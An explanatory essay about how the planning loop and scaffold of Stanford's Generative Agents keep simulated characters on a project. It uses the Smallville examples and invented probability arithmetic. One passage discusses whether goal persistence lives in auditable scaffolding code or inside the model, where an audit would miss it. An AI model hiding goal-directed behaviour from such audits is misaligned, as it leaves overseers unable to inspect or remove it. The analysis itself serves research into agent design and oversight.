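# Day Planning and Persistence in Generative Agents: Does the Model or the Planning Loop Keep to a Project?

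## The problem the day plan was built to solve

A generative agent is a simulated character whose behaviour comes from a language model (a program that continues text), a memory and other program parts. In a game-like world, the character gets up, has breakfast, goes to work, talks to the neighbours and goes to bed, without a programmer scripting these actions in advance. In the best-known design, each agent starts the morning with a day plan that lists places, starting times and durations, which the program then splits into smaller actions. Agents with such plans can spend a whole afternoon on one project, such as a piece of music or a research paper. It is not obvious whether this persistence comes from the model or from the surrounding program. The model writes every line of the plan, but the program controls when it writes one, stores the text and feeds it back later.

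*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set out the design. Game developers had wanted believable characters for decades and mostly controlled their behaviour with hand-written rules, which work for a few situations but break down in an open world. Joon Sung Park, the lead author, recalled in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) that researchers had given up on the larger goal about ten years earlier because it was too difficult. Language models made it feasible to pursue that goal again.

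### Smallville

Twenty-five agents live in Smallville, a small town drawn in the style of The Sims, with a cafe, bar, park, school, college dorm, houses and shops. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent. John Lin, for example, works at the pharmacy counter and loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory, and he likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. Apart from that text and a list of places he should know, John starts with the same software as every other agent.

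At each time step, the model writes a sentence about what the agent is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", and the game engine turns it into movement on the map. If the agent uses an object, the model also writes the object's new state, such as changing a coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Park and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation. They expected the basic architecture to stay much the same as models improved. The main run covered two game days, took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. Two game days is very short for studying long projects, because it includes only one night after which an agent could resume the previous day's work.

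The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the cafe. By the end of the run, twelve other agents had heard about it, and five of them came. When the researchers interviewed the seven who had stayed away, three cited other commitments (Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show), while four expressed interest but had not planned to attend. So the model could produce a friendly answer about the party for an agent whose plan for the day did not include it.

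Park and colleagues, who compare their agents to animated Disney characters, say they use verbs like "stayed away" and "expressed interest" as shorthand and do not mean to imply genuine agency. The same caution applies to any account of Smallville.

### What a language model keeps between calls

The agents in the simulated town rely on a language model, which takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. The model computes which token, a word or a fragment of one, is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. What it computes depends on its parameters, numbers that its developers set during training, and answering a prompt does not change them. That is why van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the model as a memory-less function, one that retains nothing after it answers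 a prompt.

A chatbot can refer back to what a user wrote ten minutes ago because the program around the model pastes the earlier conversation into each new prompt, out of the user's sight. If one prompt reads "My sister's name is Ines" and the next reads only "What is my sister's name?", the model can't answer, because the second prompt doesn't include the name.

The program code and standing prompts around a model make up its scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues prefer the word "harness"). In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) also separates the model from what surrounds it. In Foster's account, a model alone maps prompts to responses and holds no state, while an agent puts that model in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting that accumulates state as it runs.

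A simulated day is therefore a long series of separate model calls. The model brings the same general patterns from its training text to every call, such as when people eat, what students do in libraries, and how a composer works on a piece. But it gets the facts of a particular agent's day only from text that the scaffold supplies. In Smallville, the scaffold supplies these facts in three ways besides the plan itself.

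The memory stream is a dated list of entries in ordinary English, each stored with the time the program last used it. Entries cover what the agent does, what it perceives others doing and the state of things nearby: Isabella is setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, the refrigerator is empty. The list also includes the agent's plans and reflections.

Retrieval selects the entries for a given prompt. In 2023 the whole stream did not fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, and Park and colleagues add that the full record can distract the model anyway. Their scaffold favours entries that are recent, that the model rated as important when they were recorded, and that are relevant to the current situation. When the researchers asked what Isabella was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a vague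 answer about events, projects and cleanliness in a cafe, while a selection of relevant entries produced an answer about the Valentine's party. Selection can also fail. In one interview the agent Tom was sure that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but unsure whether there was a party, because the scaffold had retrieved the entry about his intention and missed the one about the party itself.

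Reflection condenses many entries into a few general statements. Two or three times a game day, after enough important events have accumulated, the scaffold gives the model the hundred most recent entries and requests three broad questions that they could answer. It then retrieves entries relevant to each question, and the model writes down what it infers from them, citing the entries it used. For example, scattered entries about a student named Klaus Mueller reading and taking notes led to the statement that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. When Klaus was asked whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he merely kept passing, if he had only raw observations. With reflections, he named Maria, who shares his interest in research. The statement about Klaus's dedication can also return in later prompts and tilt them towards his research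 paper, which makes reflection a possible source of steadiness that doesn't depend on a plan.

### Three lunches

Park and colleagues argue that an agent also needs planning, and they use Klaus as an example. If a researcher prompts the model with Klaus's background and the time of day and asks what he should do at that moment, Klaus eats lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00.

Each answer is plausible on its own. Students do eat at noon, at half past, and at one, so a model that continues text in a likely way can choose lunch each time. Klaus's three lunches are absurd only as a sequence, and no single call to the model covers all three times. Park and colleagues write, "Optimizing for believability in the moment sacrifices believability over time."

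The remedy is to have the model write the sequence in advance. In the planned version, Klaus eats lunch at Hobbs Cafe at 12:00 while reading, works on his research paper in the library from 1:00 and takes a walk in the park at 3:00. Park (2024) still gave the same reason for the planner in *Architecting Generative Agents*, a set of lecture slides for Stanford students: a model can produce plausible behaviour for a situation, but an agent has to plan over a longer stretch of time.

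As evidence for planning, the story is weaker than it looks. The prompt that Park and colleagues describe holds Klaus's background and the time, and they mention no record of the lunch at noon. A model cannot take account of a meal that appears nowhere in its input. One extra line stating that Klaus had just eaten might have stopped the repetition without any plan at all. Nor do they report how often the model sent Klaus back to the table; they offer the case as an illustration, not as an experiment. (They did run an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system, and human judges found the agents' interview answers somewhat less believable without access to plans.)

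Still, memory and planning would repair different faults. A record of the past can keep Klaus from eating lunch twice, but it does not bring him to the library at 1:00, because a nap, a chat or a game of pool would be just as plausible after lunch as an hour on his gentrification paper. Something has to favour the paper over these alternatives at 1:00, and again at 1:30 and 2:00. The day plan does this by scheduling the work in advance. The example of the three lunches does not show whether the model would have kept to the paper without a plan, given a decent record of the morning.

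The word "believability" also deserves some suspicion. Park and colleagues wanted characters that look alive to a viewer, which didn't require Klaus to finish his paper. An afternoon at a library desk can look right even if nothing in the system would keep him there once something went wrong.

### Continuity and persistence

Continuity means that successive actions belong to the same activity, while persistence means keeping to a project through interruptions and obstacles, and changing methods when the old ones stop working.

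An invented example shows how much continuity and persistence can differ. Eddy Lin's plan has him composing at his keyboard from 1:00 to 5:00, but the keyboard breaks at 2:00. If the program just follows the plan, Eddy tries out a melody on the broken keyboard at 2:15 and polishes the ending at 4:30. Every action belongs to the composition, so the continuity is perfect, but there is no persistence because the broken keyboard doesn't change what he does. If Eddy had borrowed a piano and returned to the piece at 6:00, his afternoon would have shown less continuity and more persistence.

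Steady work through an undisturbed afternoon is therefore poor evidence of persistence. Researchers who grade AI systems on how well they hold a goal include disturbances in their scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari. A system reaches level 2 if it maintains a goal within a single context or over a short horizon, and level 3 if it maintains the goal across distractors or moderate perturbations. Eddy would have trouble reaching level 3, given how he behaved at the dead keyboard.

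A system can pursue a goal reliably without having a mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that moves reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, which it can do without wanting to win. But a definition that doesn't require a mind can be too broad. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) summarises Heylighen's account, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances leave it within the range of states from which it returns to the same end. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl fits that description, so Heylighen adds a further condition to exclude it. An agent that returns to its composition after a chat might be doing something more sophisticated than the ball, or it might only be reading the next line of its schedule.

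The source of persistence matters outside simulated towns because safety arguments often treat the lasting pursuit of a goal as a mark that separates agents from tools. Foster's definition of agency begins with "persistent, goal-directed computation". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes that the degree of agency helps to tell a dangerous competitor from a useful tool, and argues that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal. It also grants that scaffolding can make even a plain language model goal-directed by writing the goals into the input at every action, which is close to what a day plan does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) applies these ideas to a design in which the predictor keeps no state between queries and any agency the system needs goes into scaffolding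 code that people can audit. Its safety proof covers the predictor, not agents built on top of it. If the persistence of generative agents comes from the planning loop, a developer can find it, read it and delete it, but if it comes from the model, some of it will survive the deletion and an audit of the code will miss it.

An agent's steady work on a project has four possible explanations. It may come from the language model, whose training text is full of people sticking with a piece of work, so the agent would continue a project with little help from the program around the model. It may come from the planning loop, which stores a commitment as text and returns it to a model that would otherwise drift from one plausible act to the next. It may require both, with the model producing sensible plans and repairs and the loop keeping a record of the plan to be repaired. Or there may be no persistence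 to explain, because the agent is only following a schedule in a town where little goes wrong.

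## How a day is broken into five-minute actions

To tell whether the language model or the planning loop keeps a project going through the afternoon, we need to know which decisions each one makes and when. Park and colleagues explain the loop using the example of Eddy Lin, a nineteen-year-old music student, on Wednesday, February 13. The same cycle runs for every agent at every time step of the game. In the pseudocode below, MODEL marks a call to the language model, and everything else is ordinary program code.

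```
at every time step:
    new_day = today's date differs from the date at the last step
    events  = what the agent perceives nearby (store them)
    related = memories retrieved for those events

    if new_day:
        outline = MODEL(description + yesterday + unfinished list)
        store the outline
    if the near future has no detailed entries yet:
        hours   = MODEL(split the coming outline entry into hours)
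        actions = MODEL(split the coming hour into 5-15 minutes)
    if MODEL(description + status + event + related: react?) = yes:
        plan from now on = MODEL(write it anew)
        if the reaction involves another agent: generate a dialogue

    reflect, if enough has happened
    action = the plan's entry for the current time
    if the action is new:
        place = MODEL(choose area, then part of it, then object)
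    move the agent towards the place
```

The date test and the order of the main steps (perceive, retrieve, plan, reflect, act) come from the code that Park and colleagues released, and the contents of the calls from their paper.

### The unfinished list

The loop drafts a new plan when the date changes, and the model plays no part in this timing. At every step, the code compares the current weekday, month and day with those it stored at the previous step, and treats any difference as a new day. The loop therefore drafts Eddy's morning plan at midnight, while he is asleep, so the plan can include the hour he wakes up.

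The prompt opens with Eddy's name, age and traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable), followed by a paragraph about his life and current concerns. A numbered list then gives what he did on Tuesday, from his morning routine at 7:00 to getting ready for bed at around 10 pm. The final line gives Wednesday's date, introduces Eddy's plan for the day "in broad strokes", and breaks off after "1)".

The researchers left the line unfinished on purpose so that the language model would continue it. After a numbered list for Tuesday and a bare "1)" for Wednesday, the most likely continuation is another numbered list with times, which the code can use even though the prompt doesn't explain how to write a plan. Tuesday's list probably also affects the content of Eddy's plan, because a model that continues patterns will tend to make Wednesday somewhat like Tuesday.

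The scaffold rebuilds the paragraph about Eddy at regular intervals, so it changes over time. Each rebuild starts with three searches of his memory stream, one for his core characteristics, one for his current daily occupation, and one for his feeling about his recent progress in life. The model summarises the results of each search. The code then joins the three summaries to his name, age and traits, and keeps the result for many later prompts.

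Eddy's paragraph seems to follow that order. It starts with his studies in music theory and composition and his love of exploring musical styles, then gives his current occupation, a composition project for a college class. It ends with how he feels about his progress. He is excited about the new piece and, for the coming days, "wants to dedicate more hours in the day to work on it".

That last sentence makes Eddy's afternoon a poor test of where persistence comes from. When the model schedules four hours for the composition on Wednesday, it is continuing an input that already commits Eddy to more hours on it. The model did not have to choose the piece from several candidates, recall it, or favor it over something more tempting. The planning loop also contributes little at this point, because the day's plan does not exist yet.

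Its origin is harder to trace. If the description was produced as Park and colleagues explain, the model wrote the sentence about more hours in an earlier call, from memories that the scaffold had selected. But some of those memories derive from the text that the researchers wrote for Eddy at the start. The paper reproduces the starting text for his father, John, but not for Eddy, so a reader can't tell whether the model invented the composition or the researchers assigned it, as they did Isabella's party. A simple experiment would have helped, but Park and colleagues don't report one. They could have sent the same prompt many times with and without the sentence about more hours, and counted how often a four-hour block of composing appeared.

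### From one line to forty-eight actions

The model completes the list with a rough plan for the whole day, usually with five to eight entries. For example, Eddy wakes up and finishes his morning routine at 8:00, goes to Oak Hill College for classes at 10:00, works on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00, has dinner at 5:30, and finishes his school assignments and goes to bed by 11:00. The code required only that there be a plan covering one day, and the model chose the activities, their order and their times.

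The model then splits the entries into chunks of about an hour. Eddy's four hours of composition begin at 1:00 with brainstorming. At 4:00, he is scheduled to take a quick break to recharge his creative energy, then review and polish the piece.

The model then splits each hour into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 Eddy has a light snack, such as fruit, a granola bar or nuts. At 4:05 he takes a short walk around his workspace, and at 4:50 he spends a few minutes cleaning up. The model writes the content at every level of the plan, but the code sets how finely the day is divided. Park and colleagues note that a developer can make the divisions finer or coarser.

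The researchers split plans this way to make the agents' behavior more realistic. For example, if a plan had a single entry for four hours of painting, an artist could end up sitting motionless at a pharmacy counter. A believable painter works in a studio, gathers materials, mixes paint, takes breaks and cleans up afterwards. Splitting an activity adds variety within it, while the broader outline limits how much the actions can vary.

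When the model writes one outline line for 1:00 to 5:00, it fixes the subject of 16 to 48 later actions, because those 240 minutes are divided into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's whole day, from 8:00 in the morning to 11:00 at night, lasts 900 minutes, so at most eight lines set the subjects of 60 to 180 actions.

Without a plan, the model would choose afresh before every action. If it chose the composition 95 percent of the time, regardless of its previous choice, Eddy would stay with the piece through all 16 actions on 44 percent of afternoons (0.95 to the power of 16) and through all 48 on about 9 percent (0.95 to the power of 48). These figures are too low if the prompt includes what Eddy was just doing, because the model will then tend to continue that activity. Even so, dividing the day into finer actions gives an agent without a plan more chances to leave the composition, while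 an agent with a plan still has only one line about the afternoon's subject.

The outline fixes the subject of these actions only loosely. The three actions the paper gives for the hour from 4:00 to 5:00 are a snack, a walk and some tidying, none of which involves music. The polishing of the composition presumably happens between the walk and the tidying. The outline puts every action under the heading of composition, but the model determines how much composing takes place, and it could schedule snacks for much of the afternoon without contradicting the plan.

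A more serious oddity is the brainstorming at 1:00. Eddy has already been working on the piece for some time, and on the morning that Park and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper, he tells his father that it is due this week. A student in that position would pick up where he had stopped, but Eddy's afternoon runs from first ideas to final polish, as if he composed a whole piece between lunch and dinner. The plan keeps him on the project without tracking his progress, probably because the system contains no score. Park and colleagues describe memories of working on the composition, but no place to store the composition itself, its length or its missing sections. When the model splits up the four hours, it therefore has little to go on except what composers typically do in an afternoon.

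According to an appendix of the paper, the scaffold prepares only the high-level plan in advance and splits up the near future "just in time", because plans are likely to change. So when Eddy leaves for his classes at 10:00, his 4:00 snack probably hasn't been planned yet. The main text reads as if the model split up the entire day at once, right after writing the outline.

This timing could let the model take account of the day so far. If Eddy had a long talk with a classmate about harmony at noon, the model could work it into the afternoon's entries, but whether it can depends on what the scaffold puts into the prompt for the split. The paper includes the morning prompt word for word but only the results of the two later splits, and it does not specify how far ahead the "near future" extends.

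### Two homes for the plan

After the model writes the outline, the code saves it in the agent's memory stream with the observations and reflections. In a slide from Park's 2024 course at Stanford, Isabella's plan to decorate the cafe later in the afternoon appears alongside an action (a trip to the grocery store for party supplies) and a reflection (that she enjoys organising events and making people feel welcome).

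In the memory stream, a plan has to compete for a place in the prompt with everything else the agent has recorded. The scaffold ranks the records by a plain sum of its three retrieval criteria:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Importance is the model's rating of the record from 1 to 10. For example, cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. To measure relevance, the scaffold turns the record and the current situation into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent their meaning, and calculates how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the record. Before adding the three values, the scaffold rescales each one so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

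A plan made at midnight and not retrieved since still has a recency score of 0.94 at lunchtime, 13 hours later, because the score is multiplied by 0.995 each hour. Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 can turn this small drop into a large one. If the plan is the record that has gone unused for longest, its 0.94 becomes 0, while a record used a moment ago gets 1. Each retrieval resets the count of hours, so a plan that comes up often stays recent and is more likely to come up again. This rule alone gives a small advantage to a project that figures in many of the day's situations, without any decision by the model to favour it.

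Retrieved plans can appear in any later prompt, including interview prompts. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, the sociology student, what he would be doing at 6:00 that evening, he said he would be working on his research paper at the library. When asked about 6:00 in the morning, he said he would be getting out of bed, but he also said his typical weekday starts at 7:00. This small discrepancy is consistent with the model composing each answer separately from whatever records the scaffold supplies.

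The code released by Park and colleagues treats plans somewhat differently from their paper. In the paper, the memory stream holds observations, reflections and plans. In the code, the commands for inspecting an agent cover events, thoughts and chats as kinds of memory, but have no separate kind for plans. Other commands print the agent's current schedule and the original hourly schedule from before the model split it into smaller pieces.

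These commands suggest that the plan is stored both as a schedule and as a memory. The schedule supplies the entry for the current time, so Eddy does not need to remember at 2:00 that he is composing. The memory can influence what he tells his father or how he reacts to an unexpected event, but only if the scaffold retrieves it. Researchers can also print the original hourly plan, which would be a convenient reference for an agent that has strayed from it, but the model may never read that copy.

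### A place for every action

To carry out a text entry such as "take a short walk around his workspace", the scaffold needs a place on the map, which it gets by having the model make a series of choices.

The code stores the town as a tree in which areas such as houses and shops contain rooms, and rooms contain objects. Each agent has its own partial copy, which at first covers its home, its workplace and the shops it usually visits. The copy grows as the agent explores, and parts of it can go out of date while the agent is elsewhere. For Eddy's walk, the code turned part of his tree into sentences describing his position at the desk in his bedroom, the rooms and garden of the house, and some other places he knew in town. The model chooses one level at a time until it reaches the end of a branch. It picked the Lin family's house, then the garden, and finally the spot called "house garden".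 A conventional video-game path-finding algorithm then walked Eddy there.

The model changed a walk around the desk into a walk outdoors after the plan was complete. But the researchers had limited its choice of location. For every action of every agent, their prompt includes an instruction to prefer the agent's current area if the activity is possible there. This instruction may explain some of the steadiness a viewer sees in Smallville, where people stay in the library or at home for hours.

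The list of places also affects where an agent goes, because the model chooses from the places the code gives it. The paper's sample prompt lists six areas that Eddy knows. Oak Hill College isn't one of them, although his outline has him in class there at 10:00. The researchers may have shortened the list for print. If they didn't, Eddy would have had trouble getting to class even with a good plan.

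A longer list of places can cause problems too. In the two-day run, Park and colleagues found that agents chose less typical places as they learned about more of the town. Many had lunch at the cafe at first, but after some discovered a nearby bar, they began to eat there instead, although the researchers had meant the bar for evenings. The plan still called for lunch, but the model's choice of where to have it changed.

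If every action required three location choices, as Eddy's walk did, the 16 to 48 actions of his afternoon would need 48 to 144 calls to choose locations alone. The model can't drop the composition in any of these calls, because each prompt fixes the activity and leaves only the location to be chosen.

At the end of the step, the code returns a position on the map, an emoji for the viewer and a description of the action. A comment in the code gives the example "writing her next novel (editing her novel)", for a character on a sofa. The words outside the brackets seem to name the larger activity, and those inside the smaller one. If that is the general format, the description of even the smallest action includes the name of the project. A description of Eddy in the garden would then read something like "working on his composition (taking a short walk)", and anyone who judged continuity by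 these descriptions would conclude that he worked on the piece all afternoon without a break.

### John comes home early

So far nothing has disturbed the plan. The reaction check is the part of the loop that allows an agent to depart from it.

At each time step, the agent perceives what is around it. According to the paper, the game server sends the agent everything within a fixed visual range. The released code narrows this with two settings. One limits how many nearby events the agent takes in at once, so in a crowded room it perceives only the closest ones. The other makes the agent skip an event that is already among its latest memories.

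These filters affect whether the model or the code deserves credit when an agent keeps working. Park and colleagues remark that an agent who is painting at an easel and perceives the easel is unlikely to react to it. But with the second filter in place, the code drops the easel after the agent has registered it once, so the model has no further occasion to react. An hour of undisturbed painting could therefore result from sixty decisions by the model not to react, or from one such decision and fifty-nine that the code skipped.

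Eddy's father, John, passes both filters. At 4:56 pm he is back home early from work and sees Eddy taking a short walk. The code searches John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing, and the model summarizes the results. John's memories include that Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music. The scaffold then gives the model this summary, John's description, the time, his current status and the observation, and prompts it to decide whether and how John should react. The model suggests that John could ask about the composition.

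(According to Eddy's plan, he should have taken that walk at 4:05 and been tidying his workspace at 4:56. Either an earlier event had shifted his schedule or the paper's examples don't all come from the same run. Park and colleagues do not comment on it.)

The prompt includes John's status but not the rest of his plan for the evening, which affects whether he keeps to that plan. The model can judge whether John should talk to his son in the garden, but it can't weigh that against what he was going to do next. A search of his memory might retrieve the plan, since the memory stream contains plans, but in this example it didn't.

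The wording of the question matters just as much. At 2:00 in the afternoon, the model only has to judge whether a particular event calls for a response, not choose between composing and playing pool. If the answer is no, the existing entry stands. After midnight, Eddy's project comes up for decision only when a nearby event passes the filters. The model's answers may well be sensible, but the code sets up the questions so that carrying on is the default.

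If the model chooses a reaction, the scaffold has it rewrite the agent's plan from that moment on. For example, when John asks his son a question, the model rewrites John's plan for the evening. In their appendix, Park and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement that replanning could replace only the parts that strictly need to change, which implies that their version replaces more than that.

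John's greeting is also an event for Eddy, so it could change his afternoon plan too. The scaffold retrieves what Eddy remembers about his father, and the model's output determines whether he responds. If his response is treated like any other reaction, his plan can be rewritten from 4:56 on, which affects only the last four minutes of composition. Had John come home at 1:05, the rewrite would have covered 235 minutes, or 16 to 47 actions. The single line in the outline keeps those actions in place only as long as nothing triggers a reaction.

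The paper's example stops before the new plan, so it does not show whether that plan would still include the composition. Eddy's description, which includes his wish for more hours to work on it, would give the model a reason to keep it. So would the old plan if it were retrieved, as Park and colleagues mention no step that deletes it from memory. But they do not reproduce the prompt for the rewrite, so it is unclear whether the model sees the outline it is replacing. Experiments would be needed to show what agents do after an interruption.

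John asks how the composition is coming along, and Eddy answers that it is going well and that he has been walking in the garden to clear his head and find inspiration. The walk was planned as part of a break, but Eddy describes it as part of composing. The model made that connection, which was not in his schedule, when it wrote a reply from a prompt that contained both the walk and the composition. John also contributed, because he remembered the project and asked about it. When agents remember what their neighbours are working on, they can keep those projects going by asking about them.

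### What reaches Thursday

The composition block ends at 5:00 because that is its scheduled end. Park and colleagues describe no test of whether Eddy has finished the piece, and without a musical score there would be nothing to test. They also describe no list of unfinished tasks that the program carries into the next day. The day plan is designed to cover a single day, and the model writes a new one on Thursday.

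The code labels a change of date "New day" but uses a separate label, "First day", for the start of a simulation. The programmers explain in a comment that the difference matters for setting up the agent's long-term plan. One obvious reason to treat the first day separately is that a new agent has no previous day to summarise.

For every later day, the paper describes a morning prompt that includes two texts drawn from the agent's past. The first is a numbered summary of the previous day. If it lists four hours of composition, the model may well continue the pattern. The second is a description of the agent, which the model wrote from the agent's memories. The rest of the memory stream also persists overnight, but it affects the new plan only through what the scaffold selects for these two texts.

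A detail that the model invents in conversation can lead an agent to spend more time on a project. On the morning that Park and colleagues describe, John asks Eddy what he is working on before Eddy leaves for his classes. Eddy says he is writing a composition that is due this week and that he is having a lot of fun with it. The deadline does not appear in the planning prompt that the paper reproduces, so the model may have made it up during the conversation because it is the kind of thing a student would say. The code keeps records of conversations. If a later search for Eddy's feelings about his recent progress retrieved this one, the deadline would enter his description, and the next plan might give the composition even more time.

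The same route can also lead an agent away from its own concerns. While Isabella was preparing her Valentine's party, other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither idea suited her character as written, but she rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions had made the agents too agreeable. Within two game days, the interests of others had shaped hers, and when the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. If Eddy's friends kept suggesting football, his composition might similarly drop out of his description after repeated rewrites, even if the loop carried out each day's plan faithfully.

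## The case for the loop and the case for the model

Eddy Lin is composing at 2:00 on Wednesday because the language model wrote that activity into his schedule at midnight and the program now looks it up. The case for the planning loop rests on the lookup, since almost any sensible entry would have kept Eddy on task just as well. The case for the model is that the lookup is routine and the model wrote every word of the plan.

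### Carrying on as the default

Without a plan, the program would have to ask the model what Eddy does now before every action. Composing is a good answer, but so are a nap, a snack and a phone call, and each alternative makes composing less likely. When Eddy has a plan, the reaction check makes continuing it the default, so he keeps composing unless the model generates a reason to stop.

The Valentine's party fits this account too, since the four agents who were interested but had not planned to go stayed away. (The model had written their plans as well, so the case shows which text governs behaviour and leaves open where the credit belongs.)

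Some invented probabilities show how much a default could matter. Eddy's afternoon from 1:00 to 5:00 contains 48 steps of five minutes. Suppose that without a plan, Eddy has a 0.9 chance of continuing to compose from one step to the next. The chance that he composes all afternoon is then 0.9 to the power of 48, or 0.6 percent. If he instead has a plan and a 0.01 chance of abandoning it at each step, his chance of an unbroken afternoon is 0.99 to the power of 48, or 62 percent.

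Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this kind of compounding. If an agent gets through each step with probability p, and one slip ends the run, then the number of steps after which its chance of an unbroken run has dropped to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set to one half, the formula gives the last column of this table. The chances in the first column are all invented.

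| Chance of staying, per step | Unbroken afternoon (48 steps) | Ten unbroken afternoons (480 steps) | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | practically zero | 7 (35 minutes) |
| 0.99 | 62% | 0.8% | 69 (under 6 hours) |
| 0.999 | 95% | 62% | 693 (about 58 hours) |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 95% | 6,932 (about 578 hours) |

When the chance of leaving falls to a tenth, the typical run gets about ten times longer. A default that makes leaving even moderately less likely can therefore turn an agent that leaves its project within the hour into one that usually works until dinner.

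The case for the loop depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.99, which the arithmetic doesn't establish. One reason to expect a gap is that the reaction check concerns a single event, and another is that the program skips events the agent has recently registered. But when John sees his son in the garden, the prompt combines the question of whether to react with the question of what reaction would be suitable, which may make the model more likely to react. Park and colleagues also suspected that training had made their agents too agreeable. The chance of leaving also accumulates with each check. If the program ran the check every game minute instead of every five, a 0.01 chance of leaving per check would give Eddy a 9 percent chance of an unbroken afternoon. To get back to 62 percent, the chance per check would have to fall to about 0.002.

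### Per call or per minute

Whether splitting a job into finer steps makes failure more likely depends on where the risk comes from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet. The agent then has a half-life, measured in the time a human would need for the task. Under this model, the chance of completing a job is the same whether it is treated as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

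For Eddy, a risk like this might come from friends who drop by twice an afternoon on average, however finely the program divides his time. The model could also add a risk with each call, because it might choose the nap whenever the call leaves his activity open. The number of calls would then matter a great deal. If Eddy has a 0.9 chance of staying with his project at each decision, his chance of staying with it all afternoon is 66 percent with four hourly decisions and 0.6 percent with 48 decisions. The day plan mostly protects him from this second risk, by removing the calls in which the subject of his afternoon is open, and does much less to prevent interruptions from friends.

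The arithmetic also assumes that the chance stays the same all afternoon. Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, and at each turn the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The researchers then rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected by these errors.

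The result comes from adding numbers, which is a different task from staying with a piece of music. If it carries over, one lapse in Eddy's record makes the next more likely, and an agent without a plan would drift faster as the afternoon wore on. That would strengthen the case for the loop, because the program looks up the entry for 2:15 by the clock and still finds it after five idle minutes at 2:10.

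Some evidence seems to point the other way. Ord later dropped the constant rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. As an invented example, suppose Eddy has a 0.9 chance of staying with his project at each step on half of all afternoons, and a 0.999 chance on the other half. At the start, the average chance of leaving is about 5 percent per step. After an hour, most of the unsteady afternoons have already failed, and the average among those that remain is 2.3 percent. After two hours it is below 1 percent. Eddy seems to settle into his work, even though his chance of leaving stays the same throughout each afternoon.

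Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. In the invented mixture, 48 percent of single runs last the whole afternoon. If all afternoons were alike, both runs would last in 23 percent of pairs. If each pair repeats the same kind of afternoon, the figure is 45 percent, and the difference reveals the mixture. Zhao applied this reasoning to runs published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, the results of the five leading models in an earlier release counted against a risk of failure that stays level or falls during a task. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the times for humans doing the tasks.

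A single good afternoon therefore can't show how reliably an agent keeps to a project. Measuring that would require simulating Eddy's Wednesday many times from the same starting point, which was expensive in 2023, when two game days cost thousands of dollars.

The chance of an unbroken afternoon also overstates the loop's advantage, because it counts an agent who leaves for ten minutes as a failure. If Eddy has no plan, he might have a 0.9 chance per step of continuing while he is composing and a 0.5 chance per step of returning after he drifts away. He would almost never compose all afternoon without a break, yet he would spend about 40 of the 48 steps composing. If he instead had a plan, but had a 0.01 chance per step of abandoning it and never returned, he would average about 38. Without a plan, and with only a 0.1 chance per step of returning, he would average about 26. So the case for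 the loop should depend more on what brings the agent back than on how rarely he leaves, because an agent can persist with a project despite interruptions if he returns to it.

### Routines without a language model

Video-game characters kept daily routines long before language models could write them. In the fantasy game The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim (2011), a typical character repeats much the same day over and over. Scripting such days by hand is expensive, and Zhao and Szafron (2014), in *Using Cyclic Scheduling to Generate Believable Behavior in Games*, built a tool to do it automatically. (This is Richard Zhao of the University of Alberta, not the Ruiqi Zhao who wrote about hazards.)

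The designer starts with a few objectives, such as sleeping, eating, working and socialising, and sets the total hours for each and whether they must be consecutive. The designer can also pin an activity to a particular hour. For instance, if a farmer needs nine hours of unbroken sleep and has to be asleep at 1 am and 6 am, the tool can schedule his bedtime for 10 pm, 11 pm, midnight or 1 am.

A search then fills the day, starting with the longest block. It puts each block in the first position that satisfies the designer's conditions. If a later block doesn't fit anywhere, the search moves the previous one to another position and continues. Because it can try every position, it finds a schedule whenever one exists. Otherwise, the tool reports that the conditions contradict each other.

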